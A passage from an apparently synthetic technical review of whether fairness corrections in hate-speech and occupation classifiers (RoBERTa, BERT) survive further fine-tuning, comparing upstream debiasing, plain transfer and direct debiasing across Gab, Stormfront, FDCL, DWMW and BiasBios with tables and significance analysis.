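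| Gab, in-domain FPRD (lower is better) | 35.64 ± 2.2 | 37.44 ± 1.5 | 34.34 ± 3.1 | 18.68 ± 0.3 |
| Gab, IPTTS FPRD (lower is better) | 21.50 ± 2.8 | 17.67 ± 2.1 | 10.02 ± 1.1 | 4.82 ± 1.1 |
| Gab, NYT accuracy (higher is better) | 68.55 ± 20 | 75.35 ± 4.2 | 81.40 ± 1.4 | 84.05 ± 3.0 |
| Stormfront, F1 (higher is better) | 55.56 ± 0.5 | 58.43 ± 1.2 | 58.56 ± 1.0 | 53.05 ± 1.0 |
| Stormfront, in-domain FPRD (lower is better) | 20.81 ± 4.9 | 17.96 ± 3.6 | 16.42 ± 0.9 | 15.97 ± 1.1 |
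| Stormfront, IPTTS FPRD (lower is better) | 10.99 ± 5.6 | 11.58 ± 4.8 | 7.51 ± 2.4 | 3.36 ± 3.3 |
| Stormfront, NYT accuracy (higher is better) | 66.28 ± 8.1 | 74.12 ± 4.2 | 69.45 ± 4.0 | 65.23 ± 10 |
| FDCL, regularization, accuracy (higher is better) | 75.72 ± 0.2 | 76.33 ± 0.6 | 76.22 ± 0.5 | 77.30 ± 0.2 |
| FDCL, regularization, BROD accuracy (higher is better) | 73.57 ± 1.2 | 70.35 ± 2.4 | 69.29 ± 1.8 | 76.72 ± 1.1 |
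| FDCL, adversarial, accuracy (higher is better) | 75.72 ± 0.2 | 76.33 ± 0.6 | 75.88 ± 0.4 | 75.28 ± 0.2 |
| FDCL, adversarial, BROD accuracy (higher is better) | 73.57 ± 1.2 | 70.35 ± 2.4 | 71.11 ± 1.6 | 77.12 ± 1.2 |
| BiasBios, accuracy (higher is better) | 85.52 ± 0.1 | 85.81 ± 0.2 | 85.86 ± 0.1 | 85.07 ± 0.0 |
| BiasBios, true positive rate difference (lower is better) | 13.83 ± 0.2 | 12.59 ± 0.5 | 11.99 ± 0.5 | 9.61 ± 0.5 |

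(The appendix labels the last measure as an F1 difference on WinoBias, a test of how models resolve pronouns. This appears to be a mistake, because the BiasBios models predict occupations, and another table in the same appendix labels very similar figures as a true positive rate difference. That measure compares how often the model identifies the right occupation for men and for women, then averages the gaps over occupations.)

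### Two different answers on Gab

On the template sentences, most of the correction survives:

Retained share = (21.50 − 10.02) ÷ (21.50 − 4.82) = 11.48 ÷ 16.68 ≈ 69%

Plain transfer also lowers the bias, to 17.67, so 3.83 points of UBM's 11.48-point reduction come from training on twice as many posts, and the other 7.65 are its gain over plain transfer. More data can make a classifier fairer without any debiasing. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) found this with a large collection of news comments, where fairness kept improving after accuracy had levelled off, but not with a smaller dataset of social media posts.

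On real Gab posts, the same models give a very different result:

Retained share = (35.64 − 34.34) ÷ (35.64 − 18.68) = 1.30 ÷ 16.96 ≈ 8%

The gain over plain transfer is 3.10 points, because plain transfer made this gap slightly worse.

The in-domain test is even noisier than usual here, because half of the Gab test set contains only about 610 harmless posts. But noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement. UBM's FPRD was 34.34, with a standard deviation of 3.1, and it would have to be about 24 for UBM to retain 69%.

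Some of the disagreement arises because FPRD subtracts a model's overall false positive rate, which is lower for UBM because it detects hate better than the vanilla model. About 9% of the posts are hateful, and the cut-off makes the two error rates equal, so the F1 scores imply overall false positive rates of roughly 23% for the vanilla model and 19% for UBM. Adding each model's FPRD to its overall rate gives an estimate of how often it flags harmless posts that name a group: 58% for the vanilla model, 57% for plain transfer, 53% for UBM and 41% for direct debiasing. By this measure, UBM retains about 31% of the improvement, which is better than 8% but less than half the figure for templates.

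The rest probably arises because real posts, full of politics and swearing, are harder than the short, plain templates. Explanation regularization also works on real posts, where direct debiasing nearly halved the gap, but most of that improvement disappeared in the second round of training. The halves are random, so a model debiased on half A should score about the same as one debiased on half B, near 5 on the templates and 19 on real posts. After fine-tuning on half B, UBM scored 10 on the templates and 34 on real posts.

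*Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) reports that small changes to a template's wording that kept the meaning similar shifted bias scores in different directions on four language tasks. Jin and colleagues tested all their models on the same templates, so the comparison between models is fair, but another set of sentences might give a retained share well away from 69%. For a platform that wants to know whether its users will lose harmless posts, the in-domain result matters more, even though it is noisier.

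Results on the newspaper passages agree with those on the templates. UBM scores 81.40, between plain transfer at 75.35 and direct debiasing at 84.05. The retained share is 83%, but the vanilla model's accuracy varied by 20 points between runs, so that percentage is very unreliable.

### Stormfront and BiasBios

On Stormfront, unlike on Gab, UBM retains less of the improvement on template sentences (about 46%) than on real ones (91%). Templates therefore don't always exaggerate how much of the improvement survives. Plain transfer accounts for most of the 91%, however, and UBM's gain over plain transfer is only 1.54 points.

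The exception is the newspaper test, where UBM scores 69.45 and plain transfer 74.12. Direct debiasing doesn't help there either, scoring 65.23 against 66.28 for the vanilla model. Jin and colleagues suggest that half of Stormfront is too small a training set, and that its sentences differ too much in length from the newspaper passages. Size is a plausible cause, since direct debiasing on all of Stormfront raised accuracy on the same test by more than ten points. Kennedy and colleagues also got an improvement with all of Stormfront, from 92.3% to 95.4%, though they used BERT, a list of only ten identifiers and the 5,000 passages that contained them. If debiasing on half of Stormfront doesn't measurably reduce bias on newspaper text, the test can't be used to tell whether such a reduction survives fine-tuning.

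The effect is small on BiasBios, which has by far the most data. UBM narrows the gap between men and women from 13.83 to 11.99 points, which is 44% of the 4.22-point reduction from direct debiasing. Plain transfer without source debiasing narrows the gap to 12.59, so the source debiasing contributes only 0.60 points.

### The failure on FDCL

UBM leaves the classifier with more dialect bias than the vanilla model, which was not debiased. The vanilla model correctly leaves 73.57% of the tweets in African American English unflagged, compared with 69.29% for UBM with explanation regularization and 71.11% for UBM with adversarial debiasing. The retained shares are therefore negative, at about −136% and −69% respectively.

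The drop seems to come mainly from the extra round of training on FDCL rather than from the debiasing, because plain transfer falls almost as far, to 70.35%. Regularization scores 1.06 points lower than plain transfer and adversarial debiasing scores 0.76 points higher, but both differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

One explanation is that most FDCL tweets in African American English are labelled toxic. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) counted 1,265 tweets in the dataset that a dialect detector rated at least 60% likely to be in African American English. Annotators had labelled 84% of them toxic, compared with 26% of tweets in standard American English. At these rates, each of Jin and colleagues' halves would contain about 300 such tweets for training, with only about 50 labelled non-toxic. Fine-tuning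 on the second half would therefore teach the model to associate African American English with toxicity again.

But the amount of data can't be the full explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained one model on all of their FDCL tweets and another on a random third of them, and the false positive rates on African American English were 16.8% and 16.7%. Perhaps training in two stages has an effect that a single longer stage doesn't, but neither experiment tests this.

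With regularization, UBM flags about 860 more of the 20,000 BROD tweets than the vanilla model does. Some of the newly flagged tweets may be abusive or spam, since the BROD test counts every tweet as harmless. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) justifies this on the grounds that hate speech is rare, but spam also counts as harmful here and makes up around one in seven tweets in the original FDCL collection. Still, it would be surprising if most of the additional flags were correct, since accuracy on FDCL rose by only half a point.

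Debiasing on FDCL may still transfer despite this failure. When Jin and colleagues trained the source model on half of FDCL together with other datasets, adversarial debiasing for dialect left the final classifier less biased than the vanilla model.

### How much three runs can establish

With three runs per model and similar spreads, a difference between two averages has to be about 2.3 times the standard deviation to pass the usual 5% significance test. The only gain over plain transfer in this experiment that passes is the 7.65 points on Gab's template sentences. The 3.10 points on real Gab posts, the 0.60 points on BiasBios, and the Stormfront results, including the worse score on newspaper passages, do not pass.

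Comparisons with the vanilla model are slightly better supported. UBM's improvements on Gab's templates and on BiasBios pass, as does its deterioration on FDCL with explanation regularization, but all three differences include the effect of the extra data.

Three runs is a small sample for measuring fairness. Baldini and colleagues fine-tuned one large model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the classification layer and the order of the training examples. Balanced accuracy, which gives toxic and harmless texts equal weight, stayed between 79% and 80%, but the gap in error rates between texts that do and don't mention religion ranged from 11 to 30 points. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) describes a similar problem in speech recognition. Across six runs, results for Black speakers varied 2.7 times as widely as a single run's margin of error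 would suggest.

The standard deviations also leave out some sources of random variation. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reviews evidence that fairness scores change with how researchers split the data and with the random seed used in pretraining. Jin and colleagues split each dataset in half only once and started every model from the same pretrained RoBERTa. A different split or pretrained model could change the results by more than the standard deviations in the table indicate.

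### A later test with BERT

In *PEFTDebias*, Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal (2023) also used the same dataset at both stages, but with a different model and kind of correction. In the source stage, they trained BERT with counterfactual data augmentation. They then fine-tuned it to detect hate in Gab posts or to predict occupations in BiasBios.

The source stage lowered the Gab model's score on CrowS-Pairs from 62.33 to 45.63. CrowS-Pairs tests whether a language model prefers stereotyped sentences to otherwise similar ones, and a score of 50 means no preference. After fine-tuning, the classifier showed almost none of this change in bias. Its in-domain FPRD on Gab was 1.07, compared with 1.01 without debiasing (these figures are on a different scale from Jin and colleagues'), and F1 fell from 68.76 to 62.48. On BiasBios, the gap between men and women was 12.86 with debiasing and 13.05 without.

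Agarwal and colleagues call this kind of loss "fairness forgetting", and they got better results when they froze a small set of debiased parameters during fine-tuning. They don't report standard deviations, so the tiny changes in either direction could be chance. But their results fit the weak gains that Jin and colleagues measured on real Gab posts and on BiasBios, even though the two teams debiased their models in different ways.

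## Fine-tuning on a different dataset or task

A developer who downloads a debiased encoder will usually fine-tune it on posts from another platform, labeled by other annotators. Hate-speech classifiers lose a lot of accuracy when the data change, and there is no obvious reason a fairness correction should hold up better than the rest of what a classifier has learned. Jin and colleagues tested whether debiasing survives this kind of fine-tuning, using three transfers between hate-speech datasets and one between two other language tasks.

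### How much the datasets differ

In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) converted 13 datasets to a common format, kept only the English tweets and removed near-duplicates. They then fine-tuned language models on individual datasets and tested the classifiers on the others. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and for harmless tweets.

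Classifiers transferred poorly even between datasets on the same subject. CMS and AYR both deal mainly with sexism, but a classifier trained on CMS scored 87% on CMS and 52% on AYR.

The best classifier trained on a single dataset averaged 61.0 across all the test sets, and training on everything at once raised this to 70.7. Size accounts for part of the improvement, since the single dataset had only 1,147 training tweets and the combined one had 58,213. But a mixture of 1,146 tweets drawn from all the datasets still averaged 64.0. (The mixture also had equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets, so variety may not explain the whole difference.)

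Some datasets are similar enough for classifiers to transfer between them. Yin and Zubiaga describe a study by Wiegand and colleagues in which classifiers trained on any of three datasets, one of them FDCL, scored above 70 on the other two. Scores were around 60 or lower when the training or test data came from outside this group. Researchers disagree about what makes a classifier trained on one dataset work well on others. Wiegand and colleagues credited explicit abuse and less biased sampling. Swamy and colleagues tested BERT on four datasets and concluded that a large share of abusive posts helps, but FDCL had one of the smallest shares in Wiegand's study and still transferred well.

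A newer experiment separates the effect of the dataset from that of the language. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a multilingual version of BERT on OLID, a collection of English tweets labelled as offensive or not. Its macro-F1 was 0.795 on OLID's own test set but 0.431 on English tweets from another collection, MLMA. On MLMA's French and Arabic tweets, it was 0.366 and 0.254. Changing the dataset lowered macro-F1 by 0.364, and changing the language as well lowered it by another 0.065 for French and 0.177 for Arabic.

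MLMA is an extreme case because Ren and colleagues counted every tweet as offensive unless annotators had labelled it only "normal", which makes 88% of the English tweets offensive. Labelling them all offensive would score about 0.47, which is higher than the trained classifier's score.

Large safety models also perform unevenly across datasets. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ready-made detectors, including Llama Guard 3, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta. Llama Guard 3 had the highest F1 of the four (85.3) on HateBenchSet, which consists of texts written by language models, but the lowest (55.5) on Measuring Hate Speech, a set of comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit.

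Larger models seem to transfer better, since *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) reports that accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose with model size. Less weight should be given to the near-perfect transfer that Nasir, Sharma and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLMs and Finetuning*, such as an F1 of 0.992 on Gab posts for a classifier trained on Reddit posts. Some of their language models had already trained on posts from all nine datasets in the study, reviewers suspected further overlap between training and test data, and the researchers could not reproduce their own results.

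### Why a fairness correction faces the same problem

When Jin and colleagues debias a model on Stormfront, the penalty trains the encoder not to rely on "Muslim" in the kinds of sentences found there. Gab posts are longer and use the word in other contexts, where the encoder may still treat it as a sign of hate. Fine-tuning then adjusts the encoder to fit Gab's labels. If "Muslim" predicts hate in the Gab data, relying on the word again reduces training errors.

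What counts as a mistake also changes. Under a narrower definition of hate, more posts count as harmless, so a classifier has more chances to raise a false alarm. In Jin and colleagues' dialect experiment, the source dataset's "harmful" category includes spam, while the target dataset has no spam label.

*Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) notes that classifiers that rely too heavily on slurs or minority identifiers may miss hate that people express differently on another platform. If so, a model that relies less on those words could be fairer and more accurate on new data.

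Measured bias also depends on the test data. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeated an earlier evaluation of hate-speech detectors on newly generated texts. Perspective API correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones, so about 85% of its flags for this group were wrong. Almost all the other detectors also wrongly flagged many harmless texts about gay people, often ones that contained the word "gay". The original evaluation did not find this pattern. A classifier that shows little bias against a group on one dataset can therefore show a great deal on another.

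Ren and colleagues also found that a model can quickly lose what it learned from one dataset when fine-tuned on another. After they fine-tuned their OLID classifier on just 500 English tweets from MLMA, its score on OLID fell from 0.795 to an average of 0.435 across three runs (0.371, 0.686 and 0.248). When they used a much larger set of MLMA tweets but mixed in some from OLID, the score fell by only about four points.

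This gives reason to doubt that a correction will survive, but it isn't direct evidence that one won't. Offensive tweets make up about a third of OLID, so a classifier that called everything offensive would score roughly 0.25. The classifier in the worst run may simply have learned that nearly all MLMA tweets are offensive and kept much of its other knowledge. Jin and colleagues replace the classification layer and choose a new cut-off for the target data, which should reduce that problem.

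### The four transfers

In each transfer, Jin and colleagues debiased RoBERTa-base on the whole source dataset and then fine-tuned it on the whole target dataset without debiasing. For each kind of bias, they used the same debiasing methods as in the same-source experiments. The figures for Gab and Stormfront are averages over six training runs, and the others over three.

| Transfer and measure | Vanilla | Plain transfer | UBM | Direct debiasing |
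|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stormfront to Gab, F1 (higher is better) | 49.60 ± 1.0 | 47.83 ± 2.1 | 49.94 ± 1.0 | 43.37 ± 1.8 |
| Stormfront to Gab, in-domain FPRD (lower is better) | 46.43 ± 2.5 | 47.51 ± 4.6 | 42.71 ± 3.8 | 29.29 ± 1.2 |
| Stormfront to Gab, IPTTS FPRD (lower is better) | 20.01 ± 5.7 | 14.00 ± 0.8 | 12.23 ± 3.3 | 4.20 ± 1.6 |
| Stormfront to Gab, NYT accuracy (higher is better) | 72.08 ± 7.3 | 66.71 ± 10.6 | 75.34 ± 4.8 | 81.22 ± 11 |
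| Gab to Stormfront, F1 (higher is better) | 53.74 ± 2.8 | 55.79 ± 1.3 | 56.43 ± 0.6 | 51.53 ± 1.1 |
| Gab to Stormfront, in-domain FPRD (lower is better) | 18.09 ± 2.7 | 17.83 ± 2.2 | 18.03 ± 2.5 | 13.43 ± 1.5 |
| Gab to Stormfront, IPTTS FPRD (lower is better) | 11.51 ± 5.1 | 8.26 ± 2.5 | 6.86 ± 1.1 | 3.80 ± 0.4 |
| Gab to Stormfront, NYT accuracy (higher is better) | 73.06 ± 10 | 76.98 ± 1.1 | 81.18 ± 1.1 | 83.73 ± 8.0 |
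| FDCL to DWMW, regularization, accuracy (higher is better) | 91.46 ± 0.1 | 91.27 ± 0.2 | 91.39 ± 0.0 | 91.38 ± 0.1 |
| FDCL to DWMW, regularization, BROD accuracy (higher is better) | 78.77 ± 0.3 | 78.98 ± 1.1 | 80.27 ± 0.2 | 76.61 ± 1.5 |
| FDCL to DWMW, adversarial, accuracy (higher is better) | 91.46 ± 0.1 | 91.27 ± 0.2 | 91.20 ± 0.0 | 91.11 ± 0.3 |
| FDCL to DWMW, adversarial, BROD accuracy (higher is better) | 78.77 ± 0.3 | 78.98 ± 1.1 | 81.24 ± 0.2 | 77.53 ± 0.9 |
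| BiasBios to OntoNotes, F1 (higher is better) | 76.53 ± 0.2 | 76.65 ± 0.3 | 76.34 ± 0.2 | – |
| BiasBios to OntoNotes, WinoBias F1 difference (lower is better) | 8.04 ± 0.5 | 10.54 ± 0.7 | 9.27 ± 1.4 | – |

**Stormfront to Gab.** On the template sentences, UBM keeps about half of the improvement that direct debiasing achieves:

Retained share = (20.01 − 12.23) ÷ (20.01 − 4.20) = 7.78 ÷ 15.81 ≈ 49%

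Most of the 7.78-point drop comes from training on a second hate-speech dataset, not from debiasing. Plain transfer alone lowers the score by 6.01 points, to 14.00. UBM lowers it by a further 1.77 points, which is less than the 3.3 points by which its score varied between runs.

On real Gab posts, UBM retains only 22% of the FPRD reduction from direct debiasing. Its FPRD is 42.71, compared with 46.43 for the vanilla model and 29.29 for direct debiasing. Plain transfer doesn't reduce FPRD at all here, so UBM's gain over it is larger, at 4.80 points. UBM also keeps F1 at the vanilla level, while direct debiasing lowers it by six points.

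The 25 words that the penalty targets came from a classifier for Gab posts, so the debiasing on Stormfront already used some knowledge of the target dataset, an advantage that a real developer might lack.

**Gab to Stormfront.** UBM again appears to do well on the templates, with a retained share of 60%, but plain transfer accounts for 3.25 of the 4.65 points. On real Stormfront sentences, bias is almost the same for the vanilla model (18.09) and UBM (18.03).

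Jin and colleagues discount this last result because the in-domain test set is small. But direct debiasing lowered the same measure by 4.66 points, more than chance would easily produce over six runs. The test could therefore detect a reduction of that size, and UBM didn't produce one.

The newspaper passages give the opposite result, with UBM scoring 81.18 and plain transfer 76.98. Each varied by only 1.1 points between runs. This 4.20-point gain is the clearest sign in the experiment that the source debiasing itself survived. Perhaps fine-tuning on Stormfront brings the shortcut back for sentences like those on Stormfront but leaves the correction in place for other text. A similar difference between real posts and template sentences appeared when both rounds of training used Gab.

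**FDCL to DWMW.** This is the only transfer in which UBM beat direct debiasing. The vanilla model flags about 4,250 of the 20,000 BROD tweets, and adversarial debiasing applied directly to DWMW raises the number to about 4,490. With adversarial debiasing on FDCL instead, the final classifier flags about 3,750. (The retained share is meaningless here, because direct debiasing made the bias worse.)

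The likely reason is again DWMW's shortage of harmless tweets. FDCL is more than twice as large and has many more harmless tweets. But exposure to FDCL isn't enough by itself, since plain transfer scores 78.98, almost the same as the vanilla model. Adversarial debiasing adds 2.26 points over plain transfer, and regularization adds 1.29.

Oddly, debiasing on FDCL helped here, although it had not helped a model fine-tuned on more of FDCL. This could be because the earlier experiment used half as much source data, or because its fine-tuning exposed the model again to FDCL's association between the dialect and toxic labels.

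**BiasBios to OntoNotes.** The fourth transfer changes the task as well as the data, from predicting occupations to working out whom a word such as "she" refers to. WinoBias tests the second task with sentences about people in various occupations, and the bias score is the difference in F1 between those that fit gender stereotypes, such as one about a female nurse, and those that go against them.

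UBM left more bias than no transfer (9.27 against 8.04) but less than plain transfer (10.54). Jin and colleagues conclude that the debiasing worked but the transfer itself added bias. That is plausible, because biographies contain real differences in which jobs men and women hold, and a model that learns to predict occupations may absorb them. However, the difference between UBM and plain transfer is within the variation between runs. Jin and colleagues report no directly debiased model for OntoNotes, so the retained share cannot be calculated.

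### How much the source debiasing contributes

Jin and colleagues conclude that the effects of bias mitigation "are indeed transferable". The next table shows the overall improvement and the part of it due to the source debiasing. Positive numbers mean less bias.

| Transfer and measure | Improvement over vanilla | Gain over plain transfer | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stormfront to Gab, in-domain | 3.72 | 4.80 | 22% |
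| Stormfront to Gab, templates | 7.78 | 1.77 | 49% |
| Stormfront to Gab, newspaper | 3.26 | 8.63 | 36% |
| Gab to Stormfront, in-domain | 0.06 | −0.20 | 1% |
| Gab to Stormfront, templates | 4.65 | 1.40 | 60% |
| Gab to Stormfront, newspaper | 8.12 | 4.20 | 76% |
| FDCL to DWMW, regularization | 1.50 | 1.29 | – |
| FDCL to DWMW, adversarial | 2.47 | 2.26 | – |
| BiasBios to OntoNotes | −1.23 | 1.27 | – |

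The best argument for their conclusion is that UBM has less bias than plain transfer in eight of the nine rows, and the exception is tiny. If the source debiasing had no lasting effect, about half of the differences should favor plain transfer. UBM also classifies about as well as the vanilla model in every transfer, so its lower bias doesn't come from missing more hate speech, as it partly does with direct debiasing on Gab.

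The nine rows are not independent tests, though, because the three Stormfront-to-Gab measures come from one set of trained models and the three Gab-to-Stormfront measures from another. If one set happened to be unusually fair, several rows would improve together.

Few of the gains are large compared with the variation between runs. With six runs per model and similar spreads, a difference has to be about 1.3 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. The newspaper gain for Gab to Stormfront is well above that threshold, and would still be significant after a strict correction for testing nine differences. The adversarial gain on DWMW is borderline. It is significant under a standard test that assumes both models vary equally, but not under a test without that assumption, and the plain transfer model varied much more. None of the other gains is significant, including both gains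 on the template sentences, which Jin and colleagues consider the most reliable measure of identifier bias.

The gains are clearest in the two hate-speech transfers where the source dataset is more than twice the size of the target. They are too noisy to confirm in the transfer from Stormfront to Gab, where the target is almost three times the size of the source. More of the debiasing might survive when the first training stage is long and the second is short, but the datasets differ in so many other ways that four transfers are too few to tell.

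A simpler alternative further weakens the case for UBM. Jin and colleagues also took source models trained without debiasing, set the embeddings of the listed words to zero, and fine-tuned the models on the target data. This method requires the word list but no dialect labels or extra training objective.

| Transfer and measure | UBM | Plain transfer with zeroed embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Stormfront to Gab, F1 | 49.94 | 44.51 |
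| Stormfront to Gab, in-domain FPRD | 42.71 | 40.92 |
| Stormfront to Gab, IPTTS FPRD | 12.23 | 12.91 |
| Stormfront to Gab, NYT accuracy | 75.34 | 80.11 |
| Gab to Stormfront, F1 | 56.43 | 52.98 |
| Gab to Stormfront, in-domain FPRD | 18.03 | 16.35 |
| Gab to Stormfront, IPTTS FPRD | 6.86 | 8.04 |
| Gab to Stormfront, NYT accuracy | 81.18 | 81.11 |
| FDCL to DWMW, accuracy | 91.20 | 91.53 |
| FDCL to DWMW, BROD accuracy | 81.24 | 81.01 |

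(The UBM figures for DWMW are those with adversarial debiasing.)

For group identifiers, zeroing removes about as much bias as UBM but lowers F1 by three to five points, so UBM is the better choice if those points matter. For dialect, the two methods are practically tied and zeroing doesn't reduce accuracy, so using an elaborate adversary was no better than zeroing 50 words. The tie is hard to explain, because zeroing the same words without the FDCL stage left the DWMW classifier far more biased.

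On the template sentences, source debiasing adds less over plain transfer when the two stages use different datasets than when they use the same one. The gain falls from 7.65 points to 1.77 for classifiers that end on Gab, and from 4.07 to 1.40 for those that end on Stormfront. The newspaper and dialect gains rise in both cases. These comparisons are rough because the same-source experiments used only half of each dataset, but they give no general reason to think that changing datasets undoes more of the debiasing than further training on the original data does.

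Whether the debiasing counts as "transferable" depends on how a developer wants to use it. For hate speech, there is good reason to choose a debiased hate-speech encoder over an ordinary RoBERTa, since it was at least as fair on every measure, although most of the benefit on the templates would also have come from a hate-speech encoder without debiasing. The results give much less support for skipping fairness work on the target data. After the transfer from Stormfront, harmless Gab posts that name a group still had a false positive rate 43 points above the overall rate. Jin and colleagues write that UBM doesn't rival direct debiasing and that developers may still need to evaluate bias on their own task.

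### What later work adds

These results date from 2020 and 2021 and come from one fairly small model, RoBERTa-base. No one seems to have published a repeat of the four transfers on a newer model.

In the closest later test, Agarwal and colleagues took the BERT model they had debiased on Gab and fine-tuned it on LHC, a large collection of tweets labelled for hate. The in-domain FPRD was 0.32, compared with 0.34 for a model without debiasing, and the score on template sentences fell from 0.03 to 0.00. F1 rose slightly, from 91.06 to 91.63.

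All three changes are in the right direction, but the model without debiasing had so little measured bias that there was almost nothing to correct. Agarwal and colleagues also didn't include a plain transfer model, so the experiment can't show whether the debiasing or the additional training on Gab made the difference.

They also tested a change of task, from predicting occupations to judging whether one sentence follows from another. The bias test for the second task uses pairs of sentences whose right answer is "neutral", because the first sentence gives no information about gender. The model chose "neutral" for about 2% of the pairs, with or without debiasing. As with BiasBios and OntoNotes, debiasing on biographies did not help on an unrelated task when fine-tuning could change the whole model.

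Studies that altered the starting model in other ways reached different conclusions. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, found that changing BERT before fine-tuning had little effect on the final classifier's bias. By contrast, *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) suggests that models fine-tuned from an unbiased large language model will also be essentially unbiased. But it concerns stereotypes in language models, and a model that prefers no stereotype can still learn that "gay" predicts a toxic label if it is fine-tuned on a skewed dataset.

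Aguirre and Dredze (2023), in *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, report that fairness can carry over from one task to another, including a hate-speech task, when a model trains on both at once. Their method applies the fairness objective throughout training, whereas UBM applies it only before fine-tuning on the target data.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues tried to improve the training data instead. They had eight language models write comments about 34 identity groups in the voices of 2,285 invented people, then selected 67,000 of them as a training set balanced across groups. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on this set raised its average F1 on four outside benchmarks from 70.7 to 78.4. A model like this might make a good source encoder, because each group appears in its training data in many contexts and in both harmless and hateful comments. They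 did not test it after a second round of fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether its more even treatment of groups would survive training on a skewed dataset.

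## How the encoder keeps or loses the correction

Fine-tuning can change every weight in the encoder, and nothing in the target stage of UBM rewards fairness, so it is a little surprising that any of the correction survives. To explain this, Jin and colleagues examined how the model's reliance on group identifiers changes during fine-tuning. They also tried to preserve more of the correction by limiting how much the encoder could change.

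### Why fine-tuning might leave the correction in place

Training changes only what the training data touch. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, show this with a classifier that multiplies each feature of its input by a weight and adds up the results. Each training example changes the weights in proportion to

(predicted probability − label) × *x*

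If the features are word counts, a word that never occurs in the target posts has a count of zero in every *x*, so fine-tuning doesn't change its weight. Salman and colleagues use this argument to explain how a bias survives fine-tuning, but it applies equally to a correction.

They found the same effect in image classifiers. They trained one on photos in which people appeared with dogs but never with cats, then fine-tuned it on photos of dogs and cats without people. The fine-tuned model still associated people with dogs, even when fine-tuning could change every layer.

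Group names occur in hate-speech datasets, so fine-tuning on the target dataset can undo a correction. The transfer from Gab to Stormfront suggested that this may happen mainly in contexts typical of the target data.

Jin and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. During target fine-tuning, they tracked φ, the importance of group identifiers, which explanation regularization penalizes. They also tracked its gradient, ∇φ, which gives how fast φ would change if each encoder weight changed. After explanation regularization on the source data, both φ and the size of ∇φ started small and stayed small throughout fine-tuning.

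To see why the gradient matters, take a source loss with a single listed word, ℓ + αφ². At a minimum, the gradient of the whole loss is zero, so

∇ℓ = −2αφ∇φ

The classification loss and the fairness penalty push the encoder with equal force in opposite directions. Suppose α is 0.03, φ is 0.5 and ∇φ has a size of 10. Each force then has a size of 0.3. If the developer now drops the penalty and keeps training on the same data, only the classification force remains, and it pushes the importance of the word back up. If ∇φ has a size of 1 instead, the force is only 0.03. The two goals then nearly agree, because the encoder already classifies the posts well without the word and would gain little by relying on it again. (Jin and colleagues describe ∇φ itself as equal and opposite to ∇ℓ, but strictly this is true of the penalty's gradient, 2αφ∇φ.)

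A small ∇φ also gives some protection on new data. In one small step of ordinary gradient descent, the importance changes by at most

step size × size of ∇φ × size of the target loss's gradient

so a tenfold smaller ∇φ means that the first step can restore at most a tenth as much.

This protection is guaranteed only for that step, and ∇φ can grow over the many steps of fine-tuning. The new dataset changes the loss and its gradients, and the new classification layer changes φ. The source model may not be at a minimum either, because Jin and colleagues kept the version with the best F1 or accuracy. They found that low importance and small gradients went together with less bias in one setup, but they didn't alter the gradients separately to test whether fairness would change. They also didn't repeat the analysis for adversarial debiasing.

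Low importance also does not guarantee few false alarms. In the transfers between Gab and Stormfront, UBM retained only 22% and 1% of the improvement on real posts. Because φ measures the effect of removing one word, it can miss cases where the classifier relies on several words together. For example, if a post mentions both "Muslim" and "mosque", removing either one might barely change the score.

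### Whether the correction is in the encoder at all

UBM discards the source classification layer, so any part of the correction that depends on that layer goes with it. The formula for importance shows how this can happen. For the simple classification layer described earlier,

φ(*w*, *x*) = (**a** − **b**) · (*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x* without *w*))

where **a** and **b** are the layer's weights for "hate" and "not hate". The importance is zero if the encoder's summary is the same with and without the word. But it is also zero if the summary changes only in ways that the layer ignores. A new layer may pick up those changes.

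Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, tested this with gender bias. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from BiasBios biographies after debiasing the training data in several ways. They then froze the encoder and retrained only the classification layer on the original, biased data.

One way Orgad and colleagues debiased the model was to drop biographies until each occupation had as many women as men. They measured bias as the correlation between an occupation's share of women and the gap between women and men in how often the model correctly identified that occupation. Dropping biographies lowered this correlation from 0.76 to 0.32, but retraining the classification layer raised it to 0.70, so most of the apparent correction had been in that layer. They even got a correlation of 0.15 by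 training a classification layer on the balanced biographies without fine-tuning the encoder at all.

Removing names and gendered words from the biographies gave a more durable but much smaller improvement, with a correlation of 0.70 before retraining and 0.71 after. Swapping male and female terms in the training data worked better on the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, where it lowered the F1 gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 6.63 to 2.30. After retraining, the gap was 3.67, compared with 6.07 for a model without debiasing, so over half of the improvement remained.

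Orgad and colleagues also trained a separate classifier, called a probe, to recover gender from the encoder's output. They recommend this check before reusing a debiased encoder, and they name Jin and colleagues' procedure as a case where superficial debiasing could fail. In the occupation experiments, how easily the probe recovered gender explained 45% of the variation in one measure of the true positive gaps after retraining, up from 5% before retraining. For false positive gaps, the measure closest to FPRD, it explained only 5%, down from 35%. A probe may therefore be less useful for predicting false positive gaps in hate-speech detection.

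### Freezing the encoder or limiting its movement

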